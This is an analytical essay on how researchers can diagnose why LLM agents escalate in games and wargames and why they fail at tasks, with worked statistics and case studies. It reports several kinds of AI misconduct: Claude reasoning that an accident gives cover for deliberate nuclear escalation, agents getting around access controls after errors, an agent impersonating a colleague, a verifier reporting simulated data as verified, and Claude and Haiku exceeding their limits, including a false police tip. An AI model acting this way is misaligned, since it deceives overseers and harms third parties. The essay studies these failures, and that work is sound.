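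Language models seem to rarely forgive a defection. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 percent of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5 percent of the time after its opponent defected. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 83.6 and 0.3 percent. Affonso argues that forgiving 4 to 9 percent of defections prevents permanent lock-in. That may be true over a long game, but most of these games lasted ten rounds. Two tit-for-tat players who each forgave 4.5 percent of defections would still be trading defections after ten rounds about 63 percent of the time.

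However, these rates combine all opponents, including a program that always defects, which no sensible player would forgive. A model might forgive a single lapse by a cooperative partner much more often. To find out, researchers have to insert an accidental defection into a game where both players have been cooperating.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes such a test. The two sides earn the most in total when each plays 3.75. In round 6, the researchers set the opponent's move to 5.625, and the agent retaliated with 5.0. They then cut the opponent's move to 2.5, and the agent went back to 3.75. The paper calls the cut an apology, but it was a costly concession, so the result doesn't show that an explanation alone would have had the same effect.

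Echoes persist partly because an agent's own retaliation changes the evidence it sees. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model played 30-round games against five fixed strategies, seeing only the last ten rounds. Against tit-for-tat, it increasingly mistook its opponent for one that always defects as mutual defections accumulated, and it kept defecting. It ended almost half of these rounds with the wrong identification, and in 94.6 percent of those, its reasoning had reached the right answer earlier and then dropped it.

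This reasoning can be reasonable, because after ten rounds of mutual defection the two kinds of opponent look identical, and the agent could tell them apart only by cooperating once. As in Jervis's spiral model, the agent's hostility produces the behaviour it takes as proof that the other side is hostile.

Echoes may also start more often than theorists assume. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that models departed from the simple rule that best matched their play in 7 to 21 percent of rounds, while theorists usually simulate an error rate of about 5 percent. Some of these departures were probably deliberate, such as defecting near the end of a game.

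### Three models in simulated nuclear crises

Payne's tournament, which supplied the three turns scored earlier, recorded much more about each side's reasoning than these games did. In each game, two players drawn from Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash led fictional nuclear powers, one with the better nuclear arsenal and the other with the larger army. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

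On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next action, made an announcement and then privately chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. The side with the higher action gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game outright.

The accidents described earlier, which raised an action by up to three rungs, had a 5 to 15 percent chance of occurring whenever a model chose nuclear signalling or anything above it. Only the side that had the accident learned of it.

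| | Claude | GPT-5.2 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action within 50 points of the announcement | 71.7% | 75.3% | 50.0% |
| Action higher than announced | 17.8% | 9.9% | 24.2% |
| Action lower than announced | 10.5% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
| Average error in forecasting the opponent | 85 | 97 | 149 |
| Average of actual minus forecast level | −6 | +43 | −55 |
| Games won, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
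| Games won, deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The win counts exclude the three games in which a model played against itself. GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate its opponents' aggression. Gemini tended to overestimate it, which is the kind of error that feeds a spiral.

How often Claude did what it announced varied with the level of conflict. When it acted below 200, its actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time. Between 200 and 500, which covers nuclear demonstrations, threats and a first limited strike, 70 percent of its actions were higher than announced. Above 500, 60 percent were higher. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust while the stakes were low and exploiting it later, and some of Claude's private reasoning supports him.

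The numbers are weaker evidence for it than they look. The turns are sorted by the action Claude took, and an agent whose gaps were random would show a similar pattern, because its highest actions would tend to be the ones that overshot its announcements. Sorting by the announcement would avoid this. The overall match rates also imply that only about a quarter of Claude's roughly 190 turns were above 200, so the figures for the two upper levels together are based on about 45 turns.

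Accidents may inflate these figures too. Every accident raised an action by at least 50 points, enough to turn an exact match into an overshoot. Payne's counts of all-out nuclear war use the action after the accident, and the match rates probably do as well. The tournament had 46 accidents and, by the published rates, about 106 overshoots, so accidents could account for up to about four in ten overshoots.

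It is also unclear whether the announcements could have deceived anyone. One part of the paper describes them as a way to communicate within a turn, but under the detailed rules, each side sees the other's announcement only on the next turn, alongside the action itself. A false announcement could then damage the sender's reputation but couldn't mislead anyone about the action it described.

### Accidents that nobody explained

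At least one accident occurred in 18 of the 21 games (86 percent). The instructions prompted models to consider revealing their accidents, but no model told its opponent that an action had been unintended. By contrast, India admitted its accidental missile launch of 2022 within two days, and Kennedy explained the 1962 flight of a lost spy plane a day later.

Some models saw an advantage in staying silent about their accidents. Claude wrote that its accident "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". Opponents took accidents to be deliberate. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent had "a consistent escalation bias". Payne compares this to the fundamental attribution error, people's tendency to explain what others do by their character rather than their circumstances.

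But the harness encouraged this reading. When an action at the nuclear level went far beyond its announcement, the harness kept a note of it in the opponent's prompt for ten turns or more, under a heading that called such events "significant past deceptions". A large accident would apparently have gone under the same heading, so a model that treated it as deliberate was partly repeating its prompt.

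Payne also supports the claim with quotations, not a count of how often opponents considered whether an action was accidental. A better test would compare how likely opponents think it is that an action was accidental when it really was and when the same action was deliberate.

Disclosure might not have prevented much in this game anyway. Under the detailed rules, a statement made on the turn after an accident would reach the opponent a turn after that, so the opponent would already have responded once without it. In two cases, an accident raised GPT-5.2's action to all-out nuclear war, which ended the game before it could disclose the accident.

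*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the accidents only increased escalation and that they caused two of the three instances of all-out nuclear war. The objection is fair for any average that includes the accidents. By contrast, *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) added noise to some prisoner's dilemma matches by reversing each action with 10 percent probability, so an accident could turn defection into cooperation as well as the reverse. One-way accidents are still useful for studying how an opponent responds to a step nobody intended, as long as researchers don't count them as the model's own choices.

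### How much the tournament can show

The most striking result is that GPT-5.2 won none of its four games against other models without a deadline, but six of eight with one. If deadlines made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur by chance about 6 percent of the time. The mix of opponents also differed, with Claude the opponent in three of the four games without a deadline and three of the eight with one. Chance is a less likely explanation for the change in GPT-5.2's actions. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of five games without a deadline, including a game against itself, and in all eight games with a deadline.

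But each scenario either always had a deadline or never did, so the deadline's effect can't be separated from that of the accompanying story. Two of the four deadline scenarios came close to encouraging nuclear use. In one, both sides were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". The other included a statement that the nuclear taboo existed for good reason but that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully isolate the effect of time.

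The deadline probably did matter. The briefing for a third scenario, about mining rights, didn't mention nuclear weapons, but GPT-5.2 used them there too, writing on the last turn that "there is no future turn to recover". Running one scenario with and without its deadline would show whether the deadline made a difference.

The tournament's closest measure of *k* is its figures on how opponents reacted. Opponents lowered their level after 25 percent of actions at the nuclear level. For actual nuclear strikes, the paper's text gives 18 percent and a table gives 14 percent (4 of 28). *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a summary for general readers, uses the 25 percent figure. The larger problem is that Payne doesn't say how often opponents lowered their level after milder actions. Without that baseline, it isn't clear whether a nuclear threat made them any less likely to back down.

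The models also never chose any of the eight concessions on the menu, across some 650 choices. The rules may partly explain this, because they gave territory to whoever acted at the higher level.

### Competing explanations

The best-known earlier study is by Rivera and colleagues (2024), who had language models play eight nations at once. According to a Stanford HAI policy brief, the nations' actions were revealed at the end of each simulated day and added to the next day's prompts. All five models tested escalated to some degree. Those models are now several generations old, but later studies have followed the study's general approach.

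In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Elbaum and Panter reran part of that game with Mistral-7B, a small open model. Asking each nation to think privately about de-escalation before acting lowered the average escalation score from 6.37 to 2.76. Making the model's output less random lowered it to 3.33. Because the researchers changed all eight nations at once, each nation may have escalated less because of its own prompt or because its neighbours were escalating less.

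Other researchers look for the cause of escalation in the training text or the game's objectives. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, point to training text, which covers coercion and deterrence far more than de-escalation. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect the objectives. In their wargame, two nuclear powers with a border dispute avoided war, even after one side received extra tactical weapons. Nuclear weapons were used only when the researchers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

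League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and let players write their own moves, so they don't claim to have settled the matter. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying the goals and the format of the moves. That experiment would be valuable, but it would not measure a spiral, because both sides would still be reacting to each other in every run.

### Holding the opponent still

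None of these studies has a *fixed-opponent control*. In this control, the researcher runs the game with two live agents, then runs it again from the same start with a program in place of one of them. The program announces and carries out the same restrained action every turn, whatever the remaining agent does. The researcher attributes only the difference between the two outcomes to the spiral.

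Suppose an agent starts at level 20. The invented figures below are its average level on turn 10, with and without an accident that raises its own action on turn 5.

| | No accident | Accident on turn 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, restrained opponent | 180 | 200 |
| Live opponent | 240 | 400 |

With a live opponent and an accident, the agent rises from 20 to 400. With the same accident against the fixed opponent, it would still have reached 200, so the spiral accounts for 200 of the total rise of 380, or 53 percent. Of the remaining 180, the agent's own climb accounts for 160 and the accident's direct effect for 20. Reactions add 60 even without an accident (left column), so the accident set off the other 140 of the spiral's 200.

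These comparisons need many runs. If the agent's level on turn 10 varies between games with a standard deviation of 250, 50 games per cell give the difference between two cells a standard error of 50. A difference of 200 would be clear, but one of 60 could easily be due to chance.

The fixed program must not react to the agent at all. This rules out tit-for-tat, which follows a fixed rule but responds to the agent and can take part in an echo. The program also has to keep its announcements constant. The researcher has to compare the same turn in both conditions, because in a game like Payne's a restrained opponent may lose within a few turns, which leaves the agent less time to escalate.

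Restraint can also invite aggression. If the agent climbs higher against the passive program than against a live opponent, the spiral's share is negative, meaning the live opponent's reactions held the agent back, as the deterrence model predicts. It can help to add a second control in which the program replays an opponent's moves from an earlier live game, so that the agent faces the same provocations but cannot affect them.

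*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) uses a similar comparison in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. The study measures how much a change in the prompt's wording alters cooperation when two models play each other, then subtracts how much it alters cooperation when a model plays against a fixed policy. A positive result means interaction amplifies the effect of the wording. The method would need changes to measure spirals, because one of its four fixed policies is tit-for-tat, which also reacts to the other player's moves. It also ignores the direction of each change, so wording that made a model more cooperative against the fixed policies and equally less cooperative against another model would give a result of zero.

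Payne's tournament allows a very rough version of this comparison, because different pairs played the same scenario about a test of alliances. Claude and Gemini reached a maximum of 850 in 16 turns, GPT-5.2 and Claude reached 575 in 19, and two copies of GPT-5.2 never exceeded 125 in 40. Payne classes these games as a fast spiral, a moderate spiral and no spiral. But GPT-5.2 never went above 250 in this scenario, so only Claude reached 575 in the second game, which looks more like an agent pursuing its own plan than a spiral. This is weak evidence because each pair played this scenario only once. Payne has published the code, so other researchers could run the control.

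### Climbing without a spiral

An agent that escalates by its own plan should reach about the same level whether or not the opponent reacts. Its recorded plan may also show the escalation in advance. GPT-5.2's last-turn nuclear strike in the mining scenario seems to fit this pattern, because it cited the time left and the score as its reason. It might well have launched the same strike against an opponent that was ahead on territory but didn't react.

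Agents can also escalate when there is no opponent. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary tasks and simulated harmless errors, such as a missing file or a web page that would not load. In 64.9 percent of 2,000 runs with an error, the agent took an unsafe action of at least medium severity, such as getting around access controls or contacting strangers.

In one trial, the researchers asked an agent running on GPT-5.2 to open a nonexistent text file on a researcher's website. The agent guessed other addresses, searched web archives until a search engine temporarily blocked it, and then copied every text file from the researcher's public code. One of these files contained test questions about biological weapons, and OpenAI blocked the account. The agent's steps became more extreme, but it had no opponent reacting to them.

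The matching control for such a case is to remove the error and rerun the task, as Jha and colleagues did for each type of task. To show that *repeated* errors drive the escalation, a researcher would also need to vary how many times the agent fails before the task succeeds and check whether its actions get more extreme with each failure.

The harness has to stay the same in these comparisons. When GPT-5 agents faced the same missing web page, they probed the web well beyond their task in 83 of 120 runs under one harness, 49 under another, 18 under a third and none under a fourth.

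## Assigning a cause to each case

Each test described so far checks for one kind of cause, but an investigator with a log full of gaps doesn't know in advance which cause to look for. The order of the tests also matters. If software cut off half of the archive agent's command, for example, the missing files aren't evidence of poor judgement. It makes sense to start with the command's effect and work back towards the agent's beliefs, because the investigator can use software to answer the early questions with little effort, while the later ones need judgement or repeated runs.

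### Six questions in order

For each gap, the investigator answers these questions with "yes", "no" or "undetermined":

1. Did the executed action match the chosen one? This needs the command the agent wrote, the text the receiving program got and the tool's description. A difference means a path-side slip.
2. Did the chosen action match the private plan? This needs the version of the plan in force when the agent sent the command. If the agent's text beside the command still describes the planned step, a difference is an agent-side slip. If the agent also made an announcement, the investigator compares that with the private plan, and a difference suggests that the agent never meant to keep it.
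3. Did the plan follow from the stated beliefs? This needs the beliefs and rules on record and, ideally, a formula or reference player that shows what they called for. If the plan doesn't follow, the agent made a bad inference or failed to act on a correct reading.
4. Were the beliefs right? This needs the true state of the environment at the time and a list of what the agent had seen of it. The list shows whether the agent misread the evidence or never had it.
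5. Did the reasoning matter? This needs replays in which a researcher changes the stated reason and nothing else. If the action stays the same and the agent did not simply notice and correct the edit, the reasoning was probably unfaithful. A bad inference or wrong belief in the text then no longer explains the action.
6. Did the outcome depend on the other side's reaction? This needs a fixed-opponent control, or at least a timed record of everyone's moves.

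An answer of "no" to any of the first five questions, or "yes" to the last, points to a cause. The investigator should ask all six even after finding a cause. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that shows why. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator. Instead of looking Alex up, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

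The renaming and the message both took effect, so a damaged command did not cause the failure. Waiting was reasonable for an agent that believed it had asked Alex, but two of the results it received showed that it had not. The decision to rename an account was a separate error, and Wang and colleagues trace the failure to it. An investigator who stopped at the false belief would miss the renamed account, which the agent never changed back.

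The cause of some cases will stay undetermined. If an agent's action differs from its plan and it wrote nothing alongside the command, reviewers can't tell whether it made a mistake or changed its mind. Reviewers who have to choose a cause anyway tend to blame the model, because the log contains little besides the model's text. One fault can also hide another. Fixing one stage that a command passes through changes nothing if a later stage is also faulty.

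### Human raters and Cohen's kappa

People can interpret an ambiguous plan and notice a cause missing from the list. But they are slow, and the hindsight objection applies unless they judge the plan and the beliefs before seeing the outcome. Long logs are also a problem. Wang and colleagues dropped seven logs with more than 200,000 characters because "nobody, human or model, reads those in one pass".

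Labels are not much use if a second person reading the same cases would choose different ones. *Cohen's kappa* measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each used every label as often as they actually did but assigned the labels at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

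Suppose two raters sort 200 gaps into slips and everything else. Each finds 30 slips, and 20 of these are the same cases. They also agree that 160 cases are not slips, so the observed agreement, $p_o$, is 180/200, or 0.90. They would agree by chance on 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.745 of the cases. Kappa is therefore 0.155/0.255, or about 0.61. If each rater had called half of the cases slips, the same 90 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. Reports should therefore state how common each label was.

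Kappa can't detect an error that the raters share. Two raters who read only the log could agree on every case and still wrongly blame the model for commands that software had damaged.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proposes MAST, a list of 14 failure modes covering how a team of agents is designed, how the agents work together and how they check results. One mode is a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action. After several rounds of refining the definitions, the human annotators reached a kappa of 0.88. A language model acting as judge agreed with human labels 94 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. Those two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 74 percent agreement, presumably because most modes are absent from most runs.

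The 0.88 comes from people who had worked on the definitions together, so newcomers might agree less. It also measures agreement about symptoms rather than causes. Wang and colleagues assigned MAST modes to 95 failed runs and separately traced where each error began. They labelled 43 runs as having a mismatch between reasoning and action. Of these, 18 began with a bad decision, 15 with something the agent made up and 4 with a misread observation. The label describes the visible failure well, but someone who wants to fix the agent still has to ask the remaining questions.

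### Model judges

Language models can read far more logs than people can. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests how well they can identify what caused a failure. Its data set, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents. For each run, people identified the agent responsible and the *decisive step*, the step that, if corrected, would have avoided the failure. The best method named the right agent in 53.5 percent of cases and the right step in 14.2 percent. Current models are much stronger and would probably do better.

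The human labels are an imperfect standard. Wang and colleagues searched the raw logs and found that 26 of the 58 runs from one system, Magentic-One, ended when the model provider's content filter blocked the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The human annotators had attributed 21 of the 25 failures to an agent other than the orchestrator. They may have been right about which agent made the first serious error, since the search doesn't show that the runs would have succeeded without the block. But the harness produced the answer that was marked wrong, and a label made up of an agent's name and a step number has no place to record that.

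For their main study, Wang and colleagues used a model judge to find where errors enter a run. A separate instance of Claude read each log in full and completed a form with 38 fields, citing a specific step or line where a field required one. Annotators in a pilot had disagreed about the kind of error, so the study used a short decision tree to classify it. The tree checks whether the task description was defective, whether the agent asserted something it had not observed, whether it misread an observation, and whether it chose badly despite having adequate information. It also has categories for faults in tools, other systems and hand-overs between agents.

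Of the 95 failures, 42 percent started with a bad decision made with adequate information, 26 percent with a made-up fact or result, and 11 percent with a misread observation. These categories only partly match the six questions. A bad decision could be a plan that didn't follow from the agent's beliefs, or an action that didn't follow from its plan. An agent may come to believe a fact it made up, but it may also have known that it had checked nothing.

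Errors usually entered early. In the 88 runs from Who&When, the median origin was 18 percent of the way through the run, and the median distance from the origin to the visible failure was 67 percent of the run. The origin Claude identified matched the human annotators' decisive step in 40 runs, was earlier in 37 and was later in 11. When it was earlier, the decisive step usually acted on a wrong assumption already contained in a plan or a list of facts.

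On the shorter runs, which had a median of nine steps, the two were within one step of each other 66 percent of the time. Two steps picked at random from nine would be that close about 31 percent of the time, so the agreement is above chance but weaker than the 66 percent alone suggests.

In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure. Agents acted on it in 7 of those runs. In 60 others, they had the evidence but either never mentioned it or noted it and carried on. In one of these, a verifier noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" and still reported those gyms as verified. Checking whether the agent had such evidence helps assign a cause, because an agent that ignored the evidence needs a different remedy from one that never had it.

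The study has no measure, such as kappa, of how well Claude's labels agree with human ones. Wang and colleagues expect that a human check would change some of the error types. Claude read each run to its end before judging where it went wrong, so hindsight may have influenced its judgments. All 95 runs failed, so the study doesn't show how often agents ignore contrary evidence and still succeed.

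### Replays

A log doesn't show what would have happened if one thing had been different. Yang and colleagues mention Causal Agent Replay, which re-executes a run from one of its steps, so a researcher can correct a suspected step and watch what the agent does next. The repair replay they used keeps the recorded actions fixed. It therefore works well for testing a damaged command but poorly for testing a wrong belief, because an agent with the right belief would have acted differently afterwards.

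When the agent continues after a correction, the outcome depends partly on chance, so the researcher also needs to rerun the job without the correction. Suppose a run lost ten files after the agent trusted a false note. A researcher corrects the note and reruns the job from that point 20 times, and the files survive in 18. In 20 more reruns with the false note in place, they survive in 12. The estimated effect of correcting the note is therefore 30 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from about 5 to 55. Unchanged reruns will often go better than the original because the researcher chose a run that had failed.

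The replay also has to start before the error. In the 37 runs where the error entered before the decisive step, a replay from the decisive step would leave the wrong assumption in the agent's notes. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, so the agent would probably have repeated the error. They didn't rerun the agents to check.

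Replays give the strongest evidence of a cause, but they need an environment that can be reset, which rules out most live websites and anything involving real people. A sensible division of labour is for software to compare the commands, a model judge to do most of the reading, and people to check a random sample of the judge's labels, with replays saved for cases where knowing the cause would change what someone does.

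### A batch of 200 gaps

Suppose an investigator puts 200 gaps from archive jobs through the six questions. These are invented results:

| Question | Causes found | No cause found here | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the executed action match the chosen one? | 30 path-side slips | 158 | 12 |
| Did the chosen action match the private plan? | 19 agent-side slips, 10 announcements the agent never meant to keep | 157 | 14 |
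| Did the plan follow from the stated beliefs? | 36 bad inferences | 146 | 18 |
| Were the beliefs right? | 62 wrong beliefs | 121 | 17 |
| Did the reasoning matter? | 12 cases of unfaithful reasoning | 58 | 130 |
| Did the outcome depend on the other side's reaction? | 15 cases where it did | 165 | 20 |

The investigator established one cause for 136 cases, two for 24 and none for 40, making 184 causes in total.

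In one of the cases with two causes, a false note lists ten of the forty files as already archived, so the agent deletes them. It also sends a command to move the other thirty, but software cuts the command off after the twentieth name, leaving ten files in the old folder. An investigator who stopped at the first cause would record only the cut-off command, a path-side slip. If a wrong belief is the second cause in 14 of the 24 cases with two causes, stopping early would reduce the count of wrong beliefs from 62 to 48 only because investigators check for them later.

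Because some answers are undetermined, each count is a range. Wrong beliefs contributed to at least 62 cases (31 percent) and at most 79 (39.5 percent), the total if they also contributed to all 17 cases where the answer was undetermined. Leaving out the 40 unexplained cases and reporting 62 out of 160 (39 percent) would hide this uncertainty.

The investigator could replay only 70 of the 200 cases to test whether the reasoning made a difference. In 12 of them, or 17 percent, it did not. That rate applies to the other 130 cases only if those 70 are typical. Any wrong belief or bad inference found in the other 130 is a provisional explanation until someone tests them.

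### Correcting a judge's count

Now suppose a model judge looks for agent-side slips in the same 200 cases and flags 24, or 12 percent. In earlier tests on cases with known causes, it caught 80 percent of real slips and wrongly flagged 5 percent of everything else. If the true share of slips is π, the judge should flag 0.80π + 0.05(1 − π) of the cases. Setting this equal to 0.12 and solving for π gives

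$$\pi = \frac{0.12 - 0.05}{0.80 - 0.05} \approx 0.093$$

The true share is therefore about 9.3 percent, or 19 cases, which matches the result of the full procedure. About 15 of the judge's 24 flags are real slips and 9 are false alarms. The correction fixes the total but doesn't identify which flags are wrong.

With only 200 cases, the estimate is rough. The 95 percent confidence interval for the share flagged runs from 7.5 to 16.5 percent, and putting both ends through the formula gives 3.3 to 15.3 percent for the true share. This assumes the judge's error rates are exact. If they come from tests on 100 known slips and 200 other cases, the interval widens to about 2.2 to 16.4 percent. Nearly all the extra width comes from uncertainty about the false-alarm rate, because about nine in ten cases are not slips. Testing the judge on more cases that are not slips would therefore narrow the interval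 more than testing it on more slips.

The error rates also have to apply to the cases being judged. A judge may catch more slips by a model that explains each command than by one that writes little, which would make the first model seem more prone to slips. Comparing two models therefore requires measuring the judge's error rates separately for each. If the judge flags fewer than 5 percent of cases, the formula gives a negative share, which means that chance affected the count or that the false-alarm rate is wrong for this batch.

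### Claude's unintended actions on real websites

Real incidents rarely come with a complete record. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action by Claude. Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. It left out some details and the names of the organisations involved, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

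These categories sort the cases by what Claude did, so each could contain several causes. The false police tip is the easiest case to examine. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It reached a page about an unsolved homicide and sent the police a tip saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description of the perpetrator. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, among other things, but did not rule out submitting forms.

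The police confirmed that they had received a tip with that date, so the submission went through, and there is no sign that software altered it. It is harder to establish whether the tip matched Haiku's private plan, because the text doesn't show whether Haiku set out to contact the police or meant only to demonstrate how to fill in a form. Settling this requires the plan Haiku wrote beforehand, if it wrote one.

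The tip was false, since Haiku had not seen anyone in the street, but that doesn't show that Haiku held a false belief. Haiku may have thought the form was part of an exercise, which would be a mistake about its situation. It may instead have understood that real investigators would read the tip and sent it anyway. Even then, it is unclear whether Haiku broke a rule, because the ban on destructive submissions may not cover a false tip. Replaying the case on a copy of the page, with an added sentence explaining that the form goes to real police, would help to separate these explanations.

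The last question has a clearer answer. The police system flagged the tip as spam and nobody passed it on for investigation, so the other side's response limited the harm, and there was no spiral.

Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to what it calls persistence, according to a summary on a Korean developer forum, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). When Claude could not finish a task as given, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping. This tendency could have more than one cause. Claude may have treated a limit as a technical obstacle without realising it was a prohibition, or it may have recognised the prohibition and carried on. According to the summary, Anthropic also thinks some failures might have been avoidable if the tasks had clearly stated the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries. Rerunning the tasks in a sandbox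 with those boundaries stated would show how many of the workarounds disappear.

Anthropic had already tried something similar in its September 2026 assessment of earlier incidents during cybersecurity exercises. It considers those incidents significantly more severe. The researchers changed one transcript so that it gave stronger signs that the situation was real. After the change, Claude Mythos 5 was readier to admit that it might do real harm, but it still took offensive actions, so a mistaken belief that nothing was real can't fully explain what it did in that transcript. It may still have been unsure whether the situation was real, and the result is weak evidence about the October cases, which involved different tasks.

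Anthropic describes the October cases as those it has identified so far. There may be others, so even knowing the causes of all the October cases would not show how common each cause is.
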